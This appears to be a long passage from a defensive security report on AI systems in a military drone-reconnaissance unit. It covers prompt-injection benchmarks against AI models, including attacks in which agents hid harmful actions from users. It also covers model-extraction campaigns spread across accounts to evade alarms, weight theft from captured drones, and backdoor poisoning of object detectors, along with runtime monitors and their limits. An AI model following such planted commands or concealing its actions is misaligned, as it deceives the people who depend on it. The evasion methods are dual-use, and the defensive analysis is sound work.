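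Another unusual cause of the coding result is that Anthropic's safety software passes requests it suspects of involving hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of requests in the test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but this does not show that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the safety software may have diverted the most dangerous requests.

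Other developers' figures are harder to compare. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026). Without the number of attempts, these rates can't be compared with Gray Swan's figures. The gap is consistent with OpenAI's earlier results for GPT-5.6, which also failed more often when attacks came through tools and outside content (TechRepublic, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, 2026).

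Benchmarks also become outdated. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, according to The Decoder. In the September card, the rate for the same model was 4.8%, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The new attacks probably account for much of the increase. A low rate may only mean that attackers have not yet found an attack that works. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from another security company, reports successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, which did almost as well as Gemini 4 Argon in Gray Swan's December results.

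### What repeated attempts add up to

The enemy can send the reconnaissance unit many planted reports, and only one injection has to work. Attempts against the same model are not independent. If they were, the formula for false road signs would apply, and a hundred planted reports with a 0.1% success rate each would have a 9.5% chance of at least one success. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The measured rates are lower probably because almost every attack fails in some scenarios, while attacks succeed quickly in others.

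Repetition therefore helps an attacker less than the formula suggests, unless the attacker can find out which scenarios are weak. The attacker never sees the unit's summaries, but can see whether a drone stops flying over the northern road after a particular report. The unit can make such probing harder by limiting how many unverified reports from one source enter a single summary, though in a crisis the limit may also exclude reports from genuine witnesses.

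### Comparing the protections

The protections act at different points between the arrival of a report and its consequences.

| Protection | What it can do | What it costs in a fast operation |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist | Makes it less likely to follow planted commands | No extra time, but the unit depends on the developer |
| Filtering incoming text | Catches many planted commands before the model acts on them | A delay, and genuine reports held for review |
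| Limiting permissions | Keeps a misled assistant from doing much damage | Staff must do some tasks by hand |
| Separating reading from acting | Confines a planted command to the report that contains it | More computing, and details lost on the way |
| Requiring human approval | Stops wrong actions that a person can recognize | Minutes for each action, from people who have few to spare |

Training has clearly helped. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer by its screen, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. In Anthropic's September test of the same kind of task, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1. The tests may have differed, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

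The unit benefits from this only if the well-trained model is the one that answers. A headquarters that expects jamming may want a model on its own computers, which in practice means one with downloadable weights. These models tend to do much worse. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL is one such model, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a 64.7% success rate for attacks on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the unit keeps a small local model for when the link fails, the enemy could jam the link and then send the planted report. The backup model should therefore have fewer permissions than the main one.

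Filters also help. In the coding test, Anthropic's filter, which inspected material before the model acted on it, reduced the share of successful attempts from 57% to 13%. But the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40, so such a filter may do little against an enemy who can try 200 times.

Anthropic's strongest setting adds a second check that blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. With this setting on, only one of 4,400 attempts against four Claude models succeeded in the browsing test. But the attacks had been developed against an older model, so the result doesn't show how well the setting would work against an attacker who had studied it. Attackers who adapt to a published filter often defeat it, and Chhabra and colleagues cite tests in which adaptive attacks succeeded about half the time against eight defenses.

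Filters are likely to raise more false alarms at a military headquarters than in an ordinary office, because genuine military messages are full of commands. An allied unit may, for example, legitimately write "disregard my last message". If a filter flagged 20% of 200 overnight reports and an officer needed two minutes to check each flagged report, the review would take 80 minutes. Sending flagged reports to the end of the queue would save time, but an enemy could then delay someone else's report by getting it flagged, for example by tricking the sender into quoting suspicious text.

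Limiting a model's permissions works even when the model follows a planted command, because ordinary software enforces the limits. An assistant that only summarizes tonight's reports needs permission only to read them. If it has no permission to send email or change flight plans, a planted command cannot make it do either. Hatami and colleagues also recommend access credentials that expire quickly. But permissions cannot protect the summary, because the assistant needs no extra access to leave out the northern road. They can also fail when agents work together, because a compromised agent may send a request to another agent that has permission to carry it out.

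Separating reading from acting can protect more of the summary. One model, which has no access to tools, reads each report separately and fills in a form with the place, time, object type, number and source. Ordinary software checks that each field contains a permitted value. A second model sees only the forms and writes the summary or proposes a flight. The sentence in report 140 can still corrupt that report's form, perhaps by adding nonexistent trucks near the water pump, but it can no longer remove other people's sightings. At worst, the injection has the same effect as an ordinary false report, which analysts can check against other sources.

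The main argument for this design is that the second model never reads the planted sentence. Using two agents is not enough on its own. In a study that Chhabra and colleagues cite, every agent tested was vulnerable to attacks that exploited its trust in other agents. A free-text field for remarks would let commands through again, but without one the unit loses details such as a witness's impression that the trucks marked as ambulances looked heavily loaded. A reasonable compromise is to send the remarks directly to an analyst and not to the second model.

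Human approval is weakest when the approver relies on the assistant's own explanation. In Gray Swan's competition, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so in all 8,648 successful attacks the user got a misleading account or none. Hatami and colleagues add that attackers can use deepfakes to persuade a person to approve something unsafe. The approval screen should therefore get its information from the software that will carry out the action and show details such as the exact recipient of a message or the old and new routes of a flight.

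If the assistant proposes 60 actions a day and an officer takes three minutes to check each one, approvals will take three hours a day, and the officer will soon start approving actions without looking. The unit could require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse or that send information outside, and let the assistant do harmless tasks, such as sorting reports, without it. Moving a drone flight falls in between, because the unit can call the drone back, but the northern road will already have gone unwatched for an hour.

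Headquarters also has more time for checks than the aircraft does. Hatami and colleagues give the example of a protective relay in a power grid, which operates on a 4-millisecond cycle and cannot wait for a deepfake check that needs 15 to 20 seconds of recording. Operators can still use that check on the commands they receive. Similarly, the unit can spend several minutes examining a report before it reaches the assistant, but a drone about to hit an obstacle needs a limit that works immediately and does not depend on a language model.

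## Protecting the model from theft and its retraining data from corruption

Stealing a model or corrupting its retraining data helps an enemy only on later missions, whereas a false satellite position or a planted report does its damage within minutes or hours. An enemy who steals the reconnaissance unit's detector can study it for weeks before hiding trucks from it, and an enemy who corrupts the training footage has to wait until the unit installs the next version. If the unit notices the theft or corruption, this delay gives it time to react.

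A stolen copy makes evasion easier mainly because the enemy can practice on it. To test a pattern in the field, the enemy has to expose a vehicle to a drone and guess from the drone's behavior whether the pattern worked. With a copy, an engineer can test thousands of patterns in a day without leaving a trace in the unit's logs. Exact weights help most, as RAND's experiments showed, but even a rough copy is useful.

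### Stealing the file or capturing the drone

The most direct way to steal a model is an ordinary computer break-in, and a supplier may be an easier target than the unit. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that used Claude to automate its intrusions, and which the company links to Russian espionage. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system. It then spent several days reverse-engineering the system and worked out its architecture, parts list and suppliers. Anthropic does not say whether the kit contained a trained model, but the architecture alone would help an enemy build a substitute.

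An attacker may be able to extract a model's weights from a captured drone even if its storage is encrypted, because the drone has to decrypt them to run the model. *Tessera* (Naskar, 2026) demonstrated this on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer whose main processor and AI accelerator share one memory. Naskar used administrator rights, but no software flaw, to recover every byte of the weights of three small models. Someone who finds a crashed drone would still have to get its computer running and obtain those rights, so a default password could undo the benefit of encryption.

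If the software is locked, the finder can try to infer the weights from the chip's power consumption, which varies slightly with the numbers it processes. In simulations, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (*ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, 2026) found that this works well against encryption chips but much less well against neural networks. With noise-free measurements, fewer than ten were enough to recover the key of AES, a standard cipher. Making a working copy of a neural network took 5,000 measurements for eight layers and 20,000 for 11 layers, and 200,000 were not enough for 21 layers.

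With realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than ten million measurements. If a drone processes 30 images a second and each yields one measurement, that takes about four days. Someone with a captured drone has that much time, but the number of measurements grows exponentially with the number of layers. *Kraken* (2026), however, argues that an attacker often needs only some of the weights. It also shows that a desktop graphics card running a language model leaks signals that an antenna can pick up at a distance. The demonstration is a proof of concept, so the unit should secure its passwords and memory first.

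A captured drone that still works may be useful to the enemy even if it is perfectly locked. They can show pictures to its camera as often as they like and record what it detects.

### Copying a model through its answers

In model extraction, the attacker sends inputs to a model, records its answers and trains a substitute on the pairs. An alarm that counts queries per client, meaning per account or computer, can detect this, but an attacker can evade it by spreading the queries across many clients. If the alarm is set at 1,000 queries per client a day, an attacker who controls 50 clients can send 900 queries from each and collect 45,000 answers a day without triggering it.

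Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues tested this weakness in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, presented at a military communications conference in Bath in May 2026. They were concerned with command networks and critical infrastructure, where an enemy could use a copied model to prepare attacks offline. In their experiment, the attacker sent 2,500 queries to a small network that recognized handwritten digits with 98.4% accuracy. They defended it with PRADA, a published method that checks for unnatural patterns in how a client's successive queries differ. PRADA started checking a client only after 50 queries.

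| Situation | Correct share of alarms | Share of attack queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One client sends everything | 100% | 46.2% |
| 400 clients take turns, defense checks each separately | No correct alarms | 0% |
| 400 clients take turns, defense pools their queries | 100% | 83.1% |
| Same, with 99% harmless queries mixed in | 1% | 99.3% |

Each of the 400 clients sent only six or seven queries, so the defense never started checking any of them. Pooling the queries from all clients let the defense detect the attack again, until the attacker mixed in harmless queries. Judging by the numbers in the last row, the defense flagged almost everything, so its apparently excellent detection is misleading. When 99% of traffic is harmless, 2,500 attack queries make up 1% of about 250,000, and a defense that flags every query is also right 1% of the time.

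The result is somewhat less discouraging than it looks. In the published algorithm, the harmless queries come from the attacker's own clients, so an alarm about one of them still identifies the attacker. The disguise also multiplies the attacker's traffic by 100, to about 625 queries per client, so simply counting queries might reveal the attack. The experiment shows how well the attack hides but not how much it steals, because Schwarzer and colleagues give no figure for how closely the copy matched the original. The unit's detector is also harder to copy than a digit reader, because it has to locate objects as well as name them.

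An enemy would probably struggle to get 400 accounts on a closed military server where staff issue each account to a known person. A more realistic route would be a compromised allied computer that forwards requests for many users. The unit should therefore ask its partners to report which user sent each query they forward.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

The best evidence that people spread the copying of a model over many accounts comes from commercial language models. Training a model on the answers of another is called distillation, and developers routinely do it with their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of covertly distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected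 nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The September report described a larger campaign of more than 151 million exchanges from May to July, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. It peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of less than 860 per account, so many of the accounts might not have set off an alarm at 1,000 a day. Another laboratory, Moonshot, forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account a day.

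Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for what the accounts had in common. Accounts it traced to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times. In other cases, request metadata matched the public profiles of a laboratory's senior staff, or variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times. The company now tries to attribute accounts to an organization and act against them together, because banning them one by one does little to stop a campaign. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

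Other American sources describe similar behavior. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that Chinese firms used third-party routers to get around its restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. A joint warning issued in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), describes campaigns that are spread over several providers and use software to switch to another route when one is blocked.

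The companies making these accusations have a commercial interest in them, and the campaigns aimed to build competing products rather than to fool a detector. These cases are good evidence that watching one account at a time is not enough, but they do not show that anyone has copied a military model this way.

### Finding groups of accounts that work together

If an attacker hides payment and network details, the defender can examine only the queries. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested how much a defender can learn from them, using records of real chatbot conversations. The monitor in the study turns each account's queries into a topic profile, compares it with recent traffic and looks for a group of accounts whose profiles deviate in the same direction. Khilar inserted 50 attacking accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries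 a week, roughly 33 each.

The group monitors caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%, while monitors that checked accounts individually caught almost none. When ordinary questions made up half of each attacking account's queries, the best group monitor still caught the campaign in 50 to 96% of weeks, because the ordinary questions make an account less unusual without changing the direction in which it deviates.

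In these tests, however, the attackers held 14 to 50% of the accounts. Khilar found no usable detector when their share was 2.5% or lower. That is a serious problem for a commercial provider with 100,000 customers, where 50 attacker accounts would be 0.05% of the total. On a military server with 200 users, 50 hijacked accounts would be a quarter of the total and probably visible, but five would be only 2.5%.

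Harmless groups can also look like attackers. When Khilar simulated people testing the model with a standard set of questions from three or ten accounts, one monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks. If a harmless group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a fraction $\pi$ of weeks, and the monitor may raise false alarms in at most a fraction $\alpha$, then

$$\text{share of campaigns detected} \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

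If harmless activity produces the same queries as such a campaign in 10% of weeks, and false alarms are limited to 1% of weeks, no monitor that relies only on queries can catch more than 10% of these campaigns. The unit can improve on this by having its own testers register their accounts and test dates in advance, which gives the monitor information beyond the queries.

Evading detection also reduced what the attacker gained. Khilar trained a small model on the answers each campaign would have collected and measured its improvement on a math test. With 3,000 queries, answers from an easily detected campaign raised the model's score by 10.4 points, while those from the best campaign that evaded every detector raised it by 4.4. This result comes from one small model and one test, and Moonshot's method avoids the loss because real customers keep supplying natural questions.

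### Comparing the protections against theft

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) points out that a cloud service and a drone need different protections, because a cloud service has to control access without becoming less useful, while a device in the field can be captured and has limited resources. The reconnaissance unit has both sets of problems.

| Protection | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
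|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | Reading the model from a captured drone | Using the drone as it is; reading the memory, unless decryption happens inside the chip |
| Hardware that erases itself | Reading or using the captured model | Failure to trigger after a crash, or triggering in flight |
| Coarser answers | Learning from each query | Capture; legitimate users also get less information |
| Limits across linked clients | Mass copying through the server | Clients that the defender has not linked; observation from the ground |
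| Replacing a captured model | Reusing patterns made for the old one | Patterns that also work on the new one |

Naskar proposes protecting the weights in memory with a circuit that decrypts them only as they enter the AI accelerator. The usual memory encryption can make the chip fetch up to 32 times as much data as it needs, whereas the proposed circuit should slow the memory by only 1.6%. Nobody has built the chip yet, and the 1.6% estimate combines measurements on other hardware with modelling. Naskar also assumes that the attacker does not open the chip, disturb its operation or measure its power use.

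Erasing the decryption key takes much less time than erasing the model and makes the encrypted weights useless. Naskar's design wipes the key and any decrypted weights from the accelerator whenever it switches tasks, which should take less than 10 microseconds. A drone could use the same mechanism after a crash, but its makers would have to choose the trigger. A hard landing looks much like a crash, and a drone that wipes its key in flight loses its detector. The chip must also be unable to restore the key when someone switches the drone back on. The key could be loaded before each flight and kept only in memory that loses its contents without power, but the drone would then lose its detector if its computer restarted in flight.

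Coarser answers can mean returning "truck" without a confidence score. *Kraken* lists reduced precision, added noise and query limits among the obstacles to extraction through queries. The US agencies also advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, but report that copiers check for such tampering. Altering answers would be dangerous on a military server, because an allied officer wrongly suspected of copying could receive an incorrect detection and act on it, so refusing to answer is safer.

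Limits shared by linked clients have a similar drawback. If the unit treated the 50 clients in the earlier example as one group with a limit of 1,000 queries a day, the attacker would need 45 days instead of one to get 45,000 answers. But if the 50 clients were real analysts, each would be left with an average of 20 queries a day. The unit should apply such a limit only to groups it has reason to suspect, and only after someone has looked at their queries.

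The unit should assume that the enemy has the model from every drone that does not return. Evidence on how much replacing a lost model helps is mixed. RAND's spare models, trained on similar pictures, were no harder to fool than a single one, whereas the patterned umbrella seldom worked on trackers it was not designed to fool. Weekly retraining may therefore help very little if each version closely resembles the last. The unit can check by computing patterns that fool the lost version and testing them on its replacement. If the patterns still work, the unit should change the architecture or the training data as well.

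### How field footage becomes a route for poisoning

Attackers can also poison query monitors. In Khilar's tests, an attacker who increased traffic slowly over several weeks trained the monitor to accept the higher volume as normal, and the best version's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%. The unit's detector has the same weakness because it learns from scenes the enemy helps arrange.

An enemy on the ground controls only what the cameras see, but can still corrupt the images used to retrain a detector in two ways. The enemy can cause objects to be mislabeled, for instance by building a dummy launcher good enough to fool the person labeling it. The enemy can also create a false correlation in images that are labeled correctly. If all the fuel trucks on a road carry orange tarpaulins for a month, the retrained detector may rely on the tarpaulins and miss the trucks once the tarpaulins are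 removed.

Automatic labeling makes both problems worse. If the current detector labels the new footage and misses a painted truck, the next detector learns that the picture shows an empty road. A person should therefore check at least a random sample of frames in which the detector found nothing.

Limiting the number of frames the server takes from each site also reduces how much of the training data an attacker can supply. A drone that circles a staged site for one minute at 30 frames a second records 1,800 frames. If the server keeps 10,000 frames a week and includes all of these, one site supplies 18% of the training data. A limit of ten frames per site reduces that to 0.1% and loses little information, because neighboring frames are nearly identical.

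### The poisoning experiment and AutoDetect

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organization, measured how much data an attacker would have to corrupt to plant a backdoor that would make a detector report a military truck whenever a small patch appeared. They collected 1,456 public pictures containing 2,438 labeled civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They digitally inserted the patch into part of the training set and changed the labels in those pictures to "military truck". They trained two versions of the widely used YOLO detector with patches of nine sizes, which produced the ranges below.

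| Detector | Pictures poisoned | Attack success | Score on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | – | 94% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17–29% | 77–86% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35–52% | 62–75% |
| YOLOv10 | None | – | 95% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5–10% | 88–92% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17–39% | 80–86% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37–50% | 65–77% |

The F1 score falls when the detector misses objects or mislabels them. At the poisoning rates where the attack worked best, the detector performed so poorly that any test on clean pictures would have revealed the problem. The patch may not have caused detectors to mistake objects for military trucks. They were often just as likely to do so in pictures without a patch, probably because so many training labels were wrong.

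Corrupting the whole detector, as the experiment tried to do, therefore looks impractical against the reconnaissance unit, especially since an enemy who only stages scenes cannot edit labels. But an enemy may settle for a narrower effect, which the study did not test. If only 50 of the week's 10,000 frames show launchers, 20 staged frames make up 40% of the launcher examples but only 0.2% of all frames. Liezenga and colleagues also warn that attacks on simpler image classifiers already work with correct labels and fewer poisoned pictures, and could become much more dangerous if someone adapts them to object detectors.

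Their defense, AutoDetect, searches the training pictures for patches before training begins. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and tries to reconstruct it. The network learns from ordinary photographs, so it reconstructs ordinary scenes fairly well but strange patterns badly. AutoDetect measures the reconstruction error in every small square of a picture and flags the picture if the highest error would be unusual for a clean picture.

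The results use AUROC, the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen poisoned picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. AutoDetect scored 0.94 on the military pictures and 0.97 on two general collections. PAD, an older method for finding patches, scored 0.90 on the military pictures but only 0.63 and 0.73 on the general ones.

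AutoDetect works best when the patch is about as large as the squares it examines. With squares of 25 by 25 pixels, its score on one general collection fell from 0.97 for a patch of the same size to 0.53 for a 15-by-15 patch, little better than guessing. It also detected a patch showing a banana less reliably than a checkerboard patch. The tests used only digitally inserted patches and did not check whether removing the flagged pictures would repair the detector.

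Even a detector with high scores can leave a lot of frames to check by hand when few are poisoned. Suppose AutoDetect catches 95% of poisoned frames and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If 100 of the unit's 10,000 frames are poisoned, it flags 95 of them along with 495 clean ones, so only about one in six flagged frames is poisoned. Checking all 590 at 30 seconds each takes nearly five hours, which is manageable once a week. AutoDetect would probably still miss a staged scene with tarpaulins or a convincing dummy, because it contains no strange patch.

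### Updating the detector safely

No scanner recognizes every staged scene, so the unit also needs an update procedure that limits the damage from bad data. The procedure has five steps.

**The unit should record where its data and models came from.** For each frame, the server should store the drone, flight, place and time, as well as who or what labeled it. If a site later turns out to be staged, the unit can then remove all footage of it. The record should also cover any model the unit downloads as a starting point. Smith and Ingram cite the discovery in early 2024 of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site, and recommend checksums or digital signatures to confirm that a file is authentic. These records expose tampering and forged sources, but they don't reveal staged scenes, because the footage itself is genuine.

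A unit should **quarantine new footage** in a separate store while software scans it and analysts compare a sample with other sources, such as thermal images. The delay also gives deceptions time to come to light, like a "launcher" that has not moved in two weeks. But it slows the unit's response to real changes. If the enemy paints stripes on its trucks, a two-week quarantine means the detector will miss them for at least that long. The unit can release frames early once an analyst has checked them. A patient enemy can still keep up a deception for longer than the quarantine lasts.

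**Compare the new detector with the old one on a protected test set.** The people and software that prepare training data should not be able to change this set, and its pictures should come from places the enemy could not arrange, such as the unit's own training grounds. An overall score is not enough, because it can hide a collapse in one rare class. Suppose the new detector misses a fraction $q$ of the launchers that the old one found. The chance that a test with $n$ independent pictures of such launchers shows no new misses is

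$$P = (1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is 5%, the unit has a 60% chance of missing the problem with ten pictures and an 8% chance with 50. It should therefore collect many pictures of the few objects it most needs to find.

Comparing each new detector only with last week's version can hide a slow decline. If the unit accepts any detector that scores less than one percentage point below the previous one, an enemy who lowers the score by half a point a week will have lowered it by ten points after 20 weeks. Khilar recommends that query monitors keep frozen reference data beside the regularly updated data. The unit can apply the same idea by also comparing each new detector with a fixed older version.

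The test must use the exact model file that will run on the drone. Developers often compress a model so that it runs on a small computer, and Smith and Ingram describe research in which the compression itself activated hidden behavior. A detector could therefore pass on the server and fail on the drone. Even a test of the right file will miss a backdoor if no test picture contains its trigger, and the pictures become outdated as the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage.

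A **staged release** might start with installing the new detector on two of the unit's 20 drones and running the old one on the same footage at the server. Analysts then look at the frames on which the two disagree. This can reveal problems caused by weather, terrain or cameras that the test set lacks, but not mistakes that both versions make. The two drones may also film no launchers during a short trial. An enemy who has planted a backdoor can keep the trigger out of sight until the whole fleet has the new version.

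**Earlier versions for recovery.** The unit should store signed copies of several earlier versions of the detector, with the data used to train each one, where an intruder on the main server cannot alter them. It needs several because last week's version will not help if the poisoning began two months ago, and it has to work out which version predates the bad footage. With the training data, the unit can also retrain without the suspect scenes and keep the rest of what the detector has learned since. An older version will again miss any camouflage that appeared after its training.

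The ability to go back to an earlier version also lets an intruder install an older, weaker one. Smith and Ingram describe a related problem in which up-to-date AI software, to stay compatible with old model files, loads some of them in an unsafe way that can run hidden code. The drones should therefore accept only versions on a signed list, and the unit should remove any version in which it finds a serious weakness.

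## Building the monitoring and setting its alarms

A detector can have a valid signature, pass every test and run on an undamaged drone, but still miss a painted truck without producing an error message. To notice such failures, the reconnaissance unit needs runtime monitors, checks that run alongside the deployed system and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes the basic design. The monitor copies the model's inputs and answers, calculates a measure from them and compares it with what is normal. The measure is usually indirect, because the correct answers are seldom available while the system is running.

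### What to record at each layer

| Layer | What to record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Image brightness and sharpness, signal strength, samples of full frames | Blinding lights, jamming, a dirty lens | A decoy filmed in good conditions |
| Confidence and internal activity | Detection scores, a summary of the values inside the network | Patches and unfamiliar paint that disturb the network | Confident mistakes |
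| Agreement between sensors and over time | Objects that one sensor or frame shows and another does not | Patches that work on one sensor or from some angles, false positions | An attack on both sensors, a pattern that works in every frame |
| Actions | The drone's turns, speed and distances; the assistant's use of its tools | A drone creeping toward an umbrella, a command planted in a report | A sighting left out of a summary |
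| Mission results | Targets that turned out to be dummies, vehicles that others found and the detector missed | Decoys, poisoning, slow decline | Anything nobody checks afterward |
| Operators' reports | Short notes with the time and the drone's number | Odd events that no rule anticipated | Trucks that the software never showed the operator |

A detector gives confidence scores only to the objects it finds, so a truck it misses has no score. The unit should therefore also record a random sample of frames without detections. For this, it can use the sample it already checks before retraining.

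Every record should include the drone's number, the detector's version and the time. A spoofer can shift the time a satellite receiver reports, so each record should also have a serial number to preserve the order of events even if the clock is wrong. The assistant's log should list the reports used in each summary so that analysts can rerun the summary without a suspicious report.

### Monitors for unusual inputs and internal activity

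*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of monitor on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the limits the designers had set. The second measured four simple image properties, including brightness and the amount of visible edges, and rejected images whose values were rare in the training data. The third compared the model's internal activity near its output with the activity typical of correct detections.

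The model made an error on about 20% of the 2,212 test images.

| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of good images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Flight limits | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Internal activity | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The checks on flight limits and image properties hardly did better at catching errors than rejecting images at random, which would catch about a fifth of the errors if it rejected a fifth of the images. However, their main purpose is to enforce the conditions the model was designed for. The model's internal activity predicted errors better. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

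The image-property check was much better at recognizing a degraded camera image. It rejected every moderately blurred image, including the 58% that the model still got right. The reconnaissance unit could therefore use such a check to notice a dazzled or dirty camera, but not to find individual errors. The experiment included no adversarial patterns. Dario and colleagues leave the detection of those to monitors of internal activity, but did not test how well such monitors detect them.

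*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor of this type for a lidar detector. It summarizes the activity in several layers of the network over four successive frames and estimates whether the detector has missed something. In 918 of 6,019 test frames, the detector had missed at least one road user in the area ahead of the car. When the monitor was set to catch 95% of those frames, it also raised false alarms on 76% of the others. At that setting, only about 18% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 15% for frames picked at random. When it was set to catch half of the bad frames, it raised false alarms on 24% of the others.

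The detector's own confidence did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.44 compared with 0.5 for guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suspect crowded scenes are the reason, since they contain more objects to miss but also more objects the detector is sure about. A low-confidence alarm is easy to build, but it can point analysts to the wrong frames. These were natural errors, so the rates do not measure how the monitor would respond to an attack.

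### Consistency checks

A consistency check compares two answers that should agree, such as those from two models, two sensors or two moments. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a trial on a vehicle with a front camera. Researchers printed a stop sign with a pattern computed to fool the object detector, which missed the sign from 25 and 20 meters away. Another model, which outlines each object, still found the sign, and the disagreement exposed the attack. The check ran on the vehicle's own medium-performance processor. But the researchers computed the pattern against the detector alone, and an attacker who knew about the check could try to fool both models.

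A monitor can also compare successive frames. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) measured how similar the sets of detected objects were from one lidar frame to the next, on a scale where identical sets score 1. The score was about 0.8 in normal conditions and often well below 0.3 under three digital attacks. The gap is large enough that a low score would be a good alarm for attacks that make detections flicker. It would not help with a painted truck that the detector misses in every frame, because the truck's absence would not lower the score.

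*Lost in Fog* (2026) evaluates an alarm for a driving model that explains its decisions in words. The alarm sounded whenever noise in the image changed the explanation. Under mild noise, it caught 78.7% of the cases in which the planned path shifted by more than 5 meters, and raised false alarms in 4.1% of the others. Under severe noise, it caught 63.3% and raised false alarms in 27.1% of the others. The researchers used a clean copy of each image to tell whether the explanation had changed. A vehicle on a mission doesn't have that copy, so a practical version would probably do worse.

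### Drift detectors

A drift detector compares recent data with older data to find changes too small to notice in any single image. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with public data on people's incomes and counted the days on which five common methods raised false alarms. The population stability index, which compares histograms and is popular in industry, raised false alarms on all 30 days with 50 records a day, but on an average of 1.6 days with 200 records a day.

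The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, averaged less than one false-alarm day at every batch size. It also raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days when Singh had shifted the ages in the data. Maximum mean discrepancy, another method, had very few false alarms but detected almost none of the changes, so a low false-alarm rate alone doesn't show that a monitor works. Singh also reports that stricter thresholds reduced both false alarms and sensitivity. But the detailed counts are the same with and without the stricter thresholds, so they don't support the claim that false alarms fell.

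A change in the data may have nothing to do with an attack. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) reviewed 94 studies in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* and stress that some shifts are harmless and some failures cause no detectable shift. The first snow of winter changes almost every image the reconnaissance unit receives, whereas hiding launchers under farm canopies affects hardly any. The unit should therefore record the weather, locations and software updates alongside its drift measurements, so an analyst can quickly rule out ordinary causes.

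### Why most alarms will be false

Suppose the unit's drones make 50,000 detections a day and an enemy has manipulated five of them. A monitor catches 95% of manipulated detections and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal ones. That sounds accurate, but it produces about 5 true alarms and 500 false ones a day. If $p$ is the share of detections that are manipulated, $c$ the share of those that the monitor catches and $a$ its false-alarm rate, then

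$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{p\,c}{p\,c + (1-p)\,a} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.95}{0.0001 \times 0.95 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.9\%$$

An analyst who spends 30 seconds on each alarm would need more than four hours a day to find those five. When attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the catch rate. Even a perfect catch rate would raise the share of real alarms only to about 1%.

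The unit can reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only when a second check also flags the detection. Suppose the second check catches 90% of manipulated detections, also has a 1% false-alarm rate, and makes its errors independently of the first. About 4 true alarms and 5 false ones then remain each day, so nearly half are real, and reviewing them takes less than five minutes. However, the two checks together catch 85.5% of attacks, compared with 95% for the first check alone. Raising an alarm whenever either check flags a detection would catch 99.5% of attacks but produce about 1,000 false alarms a day.

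Counting individual detections also exaggerates the workload, since a truck in view for a minute can produce 1,800 detections at 30 frames a second. The monitor should combine alarms about the same object into one, so that a single strange-looking barn doesn't fill the analyst's screen with alarms.

### When two checks fail together

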